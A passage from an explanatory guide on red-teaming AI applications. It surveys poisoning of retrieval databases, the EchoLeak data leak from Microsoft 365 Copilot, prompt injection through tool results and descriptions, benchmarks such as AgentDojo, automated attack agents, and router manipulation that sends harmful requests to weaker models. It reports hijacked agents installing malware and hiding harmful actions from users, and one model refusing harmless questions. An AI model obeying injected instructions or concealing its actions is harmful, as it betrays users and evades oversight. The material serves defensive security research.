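Older attacks often met only one of the conditions. Zou and colleagues tested several on Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. In one attack, the retriever selected the planted texts almost every time, but they were strings of random characters, and the attack succeeded on 1% of questions. Another attack used text optimised to steer the model, but the retriever never selected it, and the attack succeeded on 2% of questions.

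A test of the bare model checks neither condition, because it includes no index for planted text to compete in and no planted text for the model to react to. A tester can paste a hostile review into the model's input by hand, but must then also choose the instructions and other passages around it. The shop's actual instructions and passages may lead to a different result.

### Poisoned knowledge bases

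Planting false or malicious passages in a document collection is known as poisoning. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three public sets, picked a wrong answer to each, and added five planted passages per question to databases that held millions. Their imagined attacker could neither read the database nor query the model. In one version the attacker had no access to the retriever either. In the other, the attacker had the retriever's weights and could optimise the planted text against them. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the attack success rates were:

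| Question set | Passages in the database | No access to the retriever | Retriever's weights known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 90% |

Knowing the retriever made almost no difference to the attack's success. On MS-MARCO, it raised the planted share of retrieved passages from 89% to 94%, but the attack had little room to improve. A gap of a few points is only a few questions, and Zou and colleagues suspect that optimising text for the retriever sometimes slightly damaged the text's meaning.

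The experiment favored the attacker, though. The retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model often had almost nothing else to read. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question, which is closer to what someone could do with one review or one wiki edit. Korn (2026) reports in *Architecture Matters* that the two versions of this attack still succeeded on 95% and 97% of Natural Questions, against a simple application that retrieves passages once before the model answers.

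Korn then tried one of those versions on four application designs, all using GPT-5-mini. He used 921 questions for which the retriever's top ten passages included the right evidence. The attacker knew each question and its correct answer but not the application's design. Among questions that each application had answered correctly before the poisoning, the attack succeeded on 81.9% in the simple design and 24.4% in the most resistant one, where the model writes code to work through a much larger body of text on the topic. Both designs had answered about 92% correctly without an attack, so the resistant one wasn't just failing to answer.

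A test of GPT-5-mini alone could not have predicted that spread, but Korn's experiment doesn't isolate its cause. The resistant design read far more text than the simple one, so the planted passage made up a smaller share of its evidence. This may have helped as much as any better reasoning about conflicts. A third design, in which ten agents each read one passage and then debate, did not answer 41.4% of questions even without poisoning, though Korn cautions that his version differed from the original.

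Real applications also process documents between the index and the model in ways that most of these experiments leave out. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested planted documents that software cuts into smaller pieces, which a reranker then judges. For three older attacks, with the smallest pieces tested, the best piece from a typical planted document kept only about a third of the whole document's relevance score, and all of the documents fell below the level that rerankers reliably promote. Nie and colleagues also designed an attack that accounts for splitting and reranking. Its best pieces typically kept 81% of the score, and only 7% of its documents fell below the same level.

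Their attacker didn't know exactly how the target application split its documents, but did have publicly available models similar to its retriever and reranker. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that a reranker sharply reduces the success of existing attacks. It considers an attacker who has the reranker's weights, because many rerankers are small and public. Both papers suggest that inside knowledge may have made little difference in *PoisonedRAG* only because the retrieval layer was simple. A red team that tried only the older attacks on an application with a reranker could get a reassuring result, even though an attacker who had planned for the reranker might succeed.

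Even a correctly measured attack success rate can make a defence look better than it is. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. They found that defences prevented some attacks but also produced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before. Suppose poisoning causes 40 wrong answers in 100, and a defence prevents 30 of them but introduces 10 new ones. The rate falls to 20%, but that figure doesn't show that the defence caused half of the remaining failures. They also found that the ranking of defences can change with how testers judge success.

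In all these experiments the damage is a wrong answer, but planted text can do more if the model can act. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, built agents on 18 models and gave them access to a computer's command line. A poisoned document got 15 of the 18 models to install malware while they worked on an ordinary user's request. Malicious instructions typed in directly worked on 17. The attacker didn't know the models' weights or how the retrieval worked. These figures count the models on which the attack worked, so they aren't comparable with the success rates above. Command-line access is also a dangerous permission in itself, and the models date from July 2025 or earlier.

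### When nobody has planted anything

A model can become less safe when it answers from retrieved documents, even if the library is carefully chosen. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions that a model should refuse to answer. They asked each question first alone and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

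Most of that rise occurred when the retrieved paragraphs were safe. An and colleagues judged 94.7% of the retrieved sets to be safe, and Llama 3 8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time with those sets. The rate was 31.5% with sets that contained something unsafe, but those were rare. The safe sets therefore contributed 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points (0.947 × 7.9), and the unsafe ones contributed 1.7.

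An and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, as when it used a passage about police GPS trackers to advise on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses plain questions, carries over poorly to summarising sources. The effect varied widely, and the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rose only from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with safe ones.

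The study did not establish whether the passages' topic mattered or only the extra text. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves, which let them separate these explanations. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often the models gave the correct, and therefore potentially dangerous, answer.

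| Model | No documents | Documents include the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All the documents came from Wikipedia and had not been checked line by line, so the large jump in the second column occurred without an attacker. Unrelated documents made every model safer, which suggests that extra text alone does not explain the jump. Documents on the same topic had mixed effects. When automated judges rated the answers for harm, three models were at least about as safe as they were without documents. Phi was slightly less safe and Qwen clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen's output included harmful instructions after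 a statement that the documents lacked the answer.

Harmless documents can make a model less safe, as the earlier study found, but in the newer experiment this was a serious problem for only one model in five. The two studies used different models and selected documents differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each question only once, and their judges often disagreed. They tested no commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

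Both studies also found models that looked safe for the wrong reason. With unrelated documents, many refusals were only statements that the information wasn't there. In the earlier study, Gemma 7B seemed unaffected by retrieval, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given. A developer who replaced it with a model that reads documents better might lose that apparent safety.

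### Searching the open web

When an application searches the web, its developer doesn't choose the documents it searches. In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) red-teamed four commercial models with web search, two from OpenAI and two from Google. They used an attacking model to write search requests that looked mostly harmless but were likely to bring up harmful pages that already existed, without planting any themselves. The test set had 1,500 requests in five categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. Automated detectors then checked both the application's answer and the pages it cited.

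The detectors found harmful content for 80.5% of the requests, compared with 11.6% for the best of four older methods. In about three-quarters of the cases where the detectors found a problem, the answer was fine and only a cited page was harmful. A tester who read only the answers would have missed those cases.

The older methods were designed to make a model write something harmful, so they were bound to do badly at finding harmful links. The attacking model was also trained on requests that had worked before, and without that training or any examples the rate was 31.1%. Some flagged pages may not be dangerous. A page was flagged if either of two detectors raised an alarm, and this rule could catch pages that discuss self-harm or violence responsibly.

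Ou and colleagues call their method black-box because they had no access to the models' weights or the products' search and filtering. But they knew that these products search the web and cite what they find, which was enough to lead them to inspect the cited pages.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, turned out to have the kind of flaw shown in these experiments. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can access. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could send internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at the security company Aim found the flaw, which they named EchoLeak, after spending about three months reverse engineering Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals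 broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) show that the leak depended on several parts failing together. An injection classifier missed the instructions in the email. The model followed them and put private data into a web address in its reply, and a filter meant to remove outside links let the address through. The chat window then automatically loaded content from that address. A browser rule should have blocked the request, but it made an exception for a Microsoft service that could pass the request on.

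Testing the model could at most have shown that it sometimes obeys instructions in an email. Obeying them would have leaked nothing if the chat window had refused to load outside content. The chat window's behaviour would also have been much less dangerous if the model had never received emails from strangers and private files in the same input. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the underlying weaknesses as typical of assistants built on retrieval.

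GCVE (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces the official record, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because the latter rating did not count the flaw as reaching beyond the vulnerable component. The record lists no known exploitation. Aim reported the problem in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May, and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the process was slow, partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the new kind of flaw to them.

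According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of certain answers. Microsoft (2025) expects some injections to get past its detectors and tries to design its products so that a successful one does no harm, for instance by using fixed rules to block known ways of sending data out. Such rules stop only the routes that somebody has thought of. A separate GCVE (2025) record covers a command-injection flaw in Copilot for Word that became public in October 2025.

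### What a tester needs to know about a retrieval layer

It is sensible to start by listing the sources and who could write to each, because EchoLeak began with a source that anybody could write to. For the shop, that means asking who can post a review, whether anyone checks it, and how soon it enters the index. Microsoft warns that hostile text can come from any source an attacker can influence, including emails, shared documents, web pages and tool call results. Zou and colleagues add insiders, who may be able to edit a company's private documents.

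The tester also needs to know how the software splits documents, how many passages it keeps, and whether a reranker or filter can remove any before they reach the model. Ideally the tester can see the output of each stage too, because the chat window doesn't show why an attack failed. Suppose a planted review has no effect on refunds. If the reranker discarded it, the tester has learned nothing about how the returns agent would respond to it, and a better-written review might get through. If the review reached the model and still had no effect, that is some evidence that the model resists this kind of attack.

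Permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. As Microsoft points out, these attacks rely on the application having the same access as its user. An application may have more access than its user if its retrieval layer searches everything through a single privileged account and relies on the model to withhold what the user shouldn't see. A tester who knows which account the shop's retrieval layer uses can put a harmless marker in one test customer's records, plant a review containing instructions to reveal it, and check whether the marker appears in another customer's chat.

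## Attacks that arrive through tools

A retrieval layer only brings text into an application, while tools also let the model act, for instance by sending an email or paying a refund. An attacker who gets text in through one tool may therefore be able to misuse another.

### The tool loop

An agent repeats the same few steps until it has finished its task:

1. The application's code gives the model the system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
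2. The model writes some text and, if it needs a tool, a tool call with the details filled in, such as an order number.
3. Ordinary code runs the call.
4. The code adds the result to the end of the model's input.
5. The model reads the whole input again. It either makes another call, which leads back to step 3, or gives its final answer.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to attack agents and train them to resist, describe the model's input at step t in effect as

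H(t) = (s, u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here, s is the system prompt, u is the user's request, each a is something the model wrote earlier, and each o is the tool result that came back. Nothing is removed from the list, so if the second result contains hostile instructions, the model reads them again at every later step.

Outsiders' text can enter this loop through the tool descriptions at step 1 or the tool results at step 4. In the shop, the courier company wrote the description of the tool for booking a collection, and the returns agent's model reads it in every chat, even if nobody books anything. A driver's delivery note arrives in a tool result, so the model reads it only when the agent fetches that order. The same hostile text may succeed more often in one place than in the other.

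As with retrieval, the harm from a successful attack depends on the assistant's permissions, so the same attack success rate can mean different amounts of harm. Suppose hostile delivery notes hijack the shop's assistant in 20 chats. If the assistant can only look up the current customer's order, the result is 20 misleading answers. If it can refund up to £50 per chat, the shop loses at most £1,000. If it can read all customer records and send emails, a single hijacked chat could leak every record.

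### AgentDojo

Testers can't safely give an agent access to real bank accounts, so they build simulated ones. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated workplaces: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send money to the attacker's account.

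Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task from the same workplace. The office had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker's tasks, Slack 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9, which makes

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 tests

The researchers placed the attacker's text in data that the agent had to read for the user's task and that an outsider could realistically control. After each run, a program checked the state of the workplace, for instance whether the money had moved. They avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

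They also recorded how often the agent finished the user's task, both with and without an attack. Without this measure, an agent that stops working whenever it encounters a suspicious email would look safe.

In 2024, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of tests against the best-performing agents, but the rate varied widely by workplace. Attacks on GPT-4o in the Slack workplace succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One travel attack, which required two unrelated harmful actions, never succeeded. More capable models also tended to be easier to hijack, since weaker ones often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out.

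These results are out of date. Fixed attacks of this kind stopped working on leading models in 2025, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. A simple defense made even the older GPT-4o much harder to hijack. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had a second model remove suspicious instructions from every tool result. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 57.7% to zero, though the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack also fell, from 83% to 74%. They attributed this success to weak attacks and faulty scoring in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks, and called for harder tests.

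Faulty scoring can make attacks look far more successful than they are. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. The user's task often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and did its job was counted as hijacked. When Shaw checked what the agents had done with the tools in 258 recorded runs, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%, or from 56 runs to 3.

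### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a three-week public competition for human attackers, with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the American and British government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

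Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a graphical interface. Each began partway through a conversation. The participant could fill in one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, and the agent then took its next turn. In one scenario, the user asked for a list of urgent emails, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

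In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply kept both the injection and the action hidden from the user. A program checked the action, and a model then checked the reply. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and, even at that low rate, succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, which exclude four from a trial round. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37. Differences between the models seemed to depend more on who had trained them than on how capable they were.

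These rates were lower than the rates at which agents obeyed, because an attack also had to stay hidden to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the secrecy check in about half of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the reply passed in only about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action. In practice, a user might miss even a badly hidden attack if the agent appears to have done its job. A more recent benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a necessary part of its work, and that it finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

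It also helped the attackers that they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause, and that the organisers asked AI companies to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also count every exploratory attempt as a failed attack, even those never submitted for judging, which lowers them. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a real product would fail.

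Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only small changes of wording. The organisers found five groups of these near-copies. The largest contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several families. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions.

The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A red team with a limited budget might learn more from attacks that beat a robust model than from a larger number that beat a weak one.

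A tester still benefits from knowing what kind of agent the target is. The organisers listed the three most successful strategies against each type of agent (tool-using, coding and screen-operating), and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. Overall, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-using agents, 3.1% against screen-operating agents and 2.5% against coding agents.

Newer models do much better against the Arena's attacks. When the attacks were rerun, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026 the rate was below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These results don't show how the models would fare against attackers who could study them and try again. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that tests must keep changing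 because real attackers adapt to each target.

### Automated red teams

Models can now do some of that adapting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, published in May, built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, with tools that have the same names, descriptions and inputs as the real ones. They also built an autonomous red-teaming agent, which starts from a harmful goal, such as an unauthorised payment, and works in a loop:

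1. It looks up what succeeded or failed for similar goals.
2. It chooses from more than 200 attack strategies and decides where to put the hostile text. For an indirect attack, the options include tool descriptions, the data in the simulated services, and "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs.
3. The target agent carries out a user's task, and a program checks whether the harmful goal has come about.
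4. If it hasn't, a model reads the record of the run and works out why. The agent may never have seen the text, or it may have seen it and refused. The attacker then changes the location or the wording and tries again, up to ten times.

The last step depends on being able to see inside the application, since the final answer doesn't show why an attack failed.

The red-teaming agent can also split an attack across several places. It might change a contact's details in one message and request a payment to that contact in another. Neither message would look alarming by itself, so a check that examines one message at a time could miss the attack.

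Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had succeeded against a stand-in agent, usually one running on GPT-5.1, and replayed them on eight other agents. Each agent combines a model with a framework, the ready-made code that runs the tool loop. The table shows the results of 1,998 indirect attacks, along with each agent's success at ordinary tasks when not under attack.

| Framework | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
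|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |

The agents almost always refused when the researchers directly asked them to pursue the harmful goals, so how the attacks presented those goals made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B has a fairly low attack success rate partly because it often fails at tasks, including the attacker's. The most robust agent in the table was also one of the best at ordinary work, so resistance to attack doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

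These rates are much higher than the Arena's, but the two sets aren't comparable. The Arena's rates include every failed attempt by every participant, while Chen and colleagues selected attacks that had already worked on a stand-in agent. That agent used the OpenAI framework, so the attacks may have suited that framework better than OpenClaw. This may have affected the ranking and could explain some of the gap between the two GPT-5.2 agents.

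By November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a stronger automated attacker, which could reliably hijack models that had seemed robust in the Arena. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent take a harmless but irrelevant action. For instance, text in a tool result might get an agent that is booking a tutoring session to record somebody's health measurements. A model may refuse a harmful goal because of the harm, even if it would otherwise obey instructions from a tool. A harmless goal removes that reason to refuse. A high success rate on this test is also less alarming than the same rate at stealing data, though attackers can sometimes combine harmless steps to cause harm. All the models tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The Gemini models were tested without Google's usual protections around them.

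OpenAI's own tests show a similar weakness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from the company's automated red-teamer, and that instructions hidden in content that agents processed succeeded 3.77% of the time. The two sets of attacks were different, so the ratio between the rates means little, but a developer who looked only at the direct-attack result would have badly underestimated the risk to an agent.

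Developers can also hire a firm to run an automated attacker. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan used one that it had trained partly on techniques from the Arena. The test replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and put hostile text only where any outsider could reasonably have placed it. Choosing those places requires knowing the application's data sources. The report warns against using the results to compare models, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models and it may be less effective against others.

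### Counting findings

An automated attacker can produce thousands of successes, and a security vendor may advertise the total. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security news report, Zorz suggests asking how many of those successes are the same attack. The report covers a study by He and colleagues, who compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two programs that learn by trial and error to write injections.

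Each program attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained the models to resist the attacks that had worked. They used two methods, one that rewards the model for good outcomes and one that has it imitate correct behaviour. After that, they tried three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The last column below gives the number of tasks that the most successful of the three hijacked.

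| Model | Retraining method | Successful attacks collected (PISmith / RL-Hammer) | Tasks hijacked after retraining, out of 40 (PISmith / RL-Hammer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reward | 7,132 / 4,282 | 19 / 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 7,132 / 4,282 | 5 / 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward | 1,783 / 1,671 | 11 / 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 1,783 / 1,671 | 8 / 6 |

PISmith always collected more attacks, but its collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first row shows a large difference, and the others differ by one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The experiment is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

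He and colleagues think the attack programs found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. Both programs are designed to encourage variety, but they reward differences in wording, which RL-Hammer could produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers used a model to identify the strategies in each program's collection of attacks, then tested how well those strategies accounted for a set of attacks new to both programs. The scores stopped improving early on, even as the collections grew. When the researchers rewarded their own attack program for finding new strategies, it scored about 0.6 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 0.2 for RL-Hammer. The scores are rough because another model assigned them, but they are more direct evidence of repetition than the retraining results. They suggest that the programs repeat a handful of strategies rather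 than a single attack.

When many reported attacks use the same trick, a developer can overestimate how much of the problem a fix has solved. Suppose a red team reports 1,000 successful attacks on the shop, of which 991 use the same trick and the other nine each use a different one. Blocking the common trick stops 99% of the reported attacks but leaves nine of the ten tricks working.

The same caution applies to the Arena's 8,648 successes, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Shaw found a more extreme case in the audited benchmark, where a software fault had kept 39 of the 43 attacks from reaching the agent. The benchmark still counted all 39 as separate trials, although the agent saw the same default content each time.

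When testing an application, it makes sense to count each combination of trick, entry point and resulting action as a separate finding. If one trick works through both a review and a delivery note, the shop may need to repair two parts. Someone who knows the design can sort findings this way, but a blind tester may know only that a refund arrived. The number of repeats is still worth reporting, because a trick that works on hundreds of tasks is more urgent to fix than one that worked once.

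### Containment and least privilege

No test can cover every trick, so developers also need to limit what a hijacked agent can do. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion from a study of agents that search computer systems for security weaknesses. Like *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it recommends treating the model as untrusted. It even assumes that the model will behave maliciously. The aim is then to contain the damage within the part of the system that the model controls. This relies on least privilege, the rule that each part should have only the permissions it needs.

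This approach doesn't require a cure for prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues point out that it also helps when there is no attacker, because an agent can delete the wrong files by mistake. It also suits developers who rent their models because, as Shaw notes, they can change what a model is permitted to do even though they can't change what it believes.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in AgentDojo. Before the agent read any outside text, its model chose the tools it needed for the user's task, and the agent could use only those. An agent that had to summarise emails could read them but not send any. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacker's tasks required changing or sending something. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried the same defence, the share of user tasks completed when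 there was no attack fell from 83% to 73%.

Removing the tools that the user's task didn't require made no difference in 17% of AgentDojo's tests, because the task required every tool that the attacker needed. This method also fails if the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need. It can't prevent an attack that only changes the agent's answer, such as a hotel listing written to make the agent recommend that hotel.

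The shop has the first of these problems, since it can't take the refund tool away from an agent whose job is to pay refunds. But it can restrict the tool's use, for example with ordinary code that sends every refund to the card that paid for the order, whatever destination the model specifies. A hostile review might still cause an undeserved refund, but the reviewer couldn't direct the money to their own account. A red team that knew about this rule would look for exceptions, such as orders paid with gift vouchers.

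## Attacks on routing and on agents that pass work to each other

The shop's £50 refund limit holds whichever model requests the refund. Other protections depend on a particular model refusing a request, or on a particular agent lacking a tool. An attacker may bypass these by steering a request to a different model, or by getting one agent to pass the request to another.

### How a router chooses

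Some routers match each request with a specialist, as the shop's does when it picks between product advice and returns. Others save money by choosing between a cheap model and a strong, expensive one. A cost-saving router is often a small neural network that gives each request x a score S(x) for how much it seems to need the strong model. The developer sets a threshold τ, and the application uses

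the strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, and the cheap model otherwise

A developer who can afford the strong model for half of all requests would set τ at the median score of a typical sample.

In a cascade, the cheap model answers first. A decision module then reads the request and the answer, and sends the request to the strong model only if it judges the answer inadequate.

Some consumer products have routers too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5 launched in 2025 with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router. The router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as asking the model to think hard. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model. "GPT-5" could therefore mean any of four models, but developers could call the reasoning model directly through the API. A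 tester who did that would have learned little about the answers ChatGPT users got from the other three.

### The model that answers

The router's choice of model can matter greatly even when nobody attacks the router. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave harmful requests to three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, a small, easily jailbroken model. The routers sent only 4%, 8% and 48% of the requests to GPT-4o. When the requests contained no jailbreak, GPT-4o refused all of them and Mistral complied with all of them. An application with the first router would have complied with about 96% of these requests, even though testing GPT-4o alone would have given an attack success rate of zero.

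The routers seemed to choose a model by subject more than by difficulty. They sent nearly all maths and coding questions to the strong model, even trivial ones. They probably classified harmful requests in everyday language as easy, and they had not been trained to send dangerous requests to the stronger model.

Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon, each choosing between models from a single company. One sent 69.3% of the harmful requests to the larger Llama model, while the other sent only 10% to the stronger Claude model. Sending few harmful requests to the stronger model is dangerous only if the weaker one refuses less often, so a tester needs to know which models the router can select and how each behaves. It also helps to log which model gave each answer. Otherwise a red team might attribute the weaker model's refusals to the stronger one, or miss a weak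 model that answers only when the stronger one is busy.

### Steering requests to the expensive model

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that users can influence the router's choice of model. They attacked four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source package, by adding a short string of odd words to each question. They used a search program to choose words that would raise the router's score. One string worked for many questions, and finding it took about half an hour or less on a single graphics processor. Telling the router that a question was complex did not work well, probably because these routers calculate a score and don't follow instructions.

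When the attacker had access to the router's internals, 73% to 100% of the questions meant for the cheap model went to the strong one, depending on the router and the type of question. The researchers then tested strings made for one router on the others. On multiple-choice questions, these strings succeeded 16% to 82% of the time, compared with 78% to 100% for strings made using the target router's internals.

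The odd words rarely spoiled the answers. On school maths problems, the application's score rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the better model was now answering them. An attacker could use this to get expensive answers cheaply, or to run up the bill of a company that pays per request.

Shafran and colleagues also tried 40 of their strings on commercial routers, without inside access, using 72 questions:

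- With Unify, 79% to 91% of the questions meant for the cheap model went to the strong one, which raised the total cost by a factor of about 1.7.
- With NotDiamond, the figure was 15% to 21%. But this router already sent 82% of the unaltered questions to the strong model, so only about 13 questions were left to redirect.
- With OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings moved every question to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost. The other 31 had no effect.

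They left out a fourth router, Martian, because it seemed to ignore the list of models they gave it.

### Steering requests to the less safe model

Attacks in the opposite direction, which push harmful requests towards a weaker model, matter more for safety. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the same four routers, set to divide requests equally between GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model. The 250 prompts were 50 harmful requests, each asked once plainly and once with each of four kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%. The table shows how often the whole application gave a harmful answer.

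| Router | No attack on the router | Attacker sees the router's scores | Attacker has no access to the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity to past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| BERT, a small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

Most of the risk was present before any attack on a router. The rate is 10.4% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mixtral, so if half the prompts go to each model, the expected rate is 43.2%, about four times the rate for GPT-4o alone. The attack on the first router raised the application's rate close to 76%, the highest that rerouting alone would be expected to produce.

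Inside information didn't always help. Against the Llama router, the attack that used the scores slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues think its garbled text made requests look more complex, so the router sent more of them to GPT-4o. The last column overstates what a complete outsider could do, because the attack it reports used the same four routers to select example questions, which a model then used to write the added text.

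### Cascades

An attacker can go after a cascade in two places, by making the cheap model answer badly and by making the decision module accept the bad answer. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, combined the two. They also derived how much worse a cascade does than its strong model alone. For a cascade of two models,

extra failures = P(the cheap answer is accepted) × (F_cheap − F_strong)

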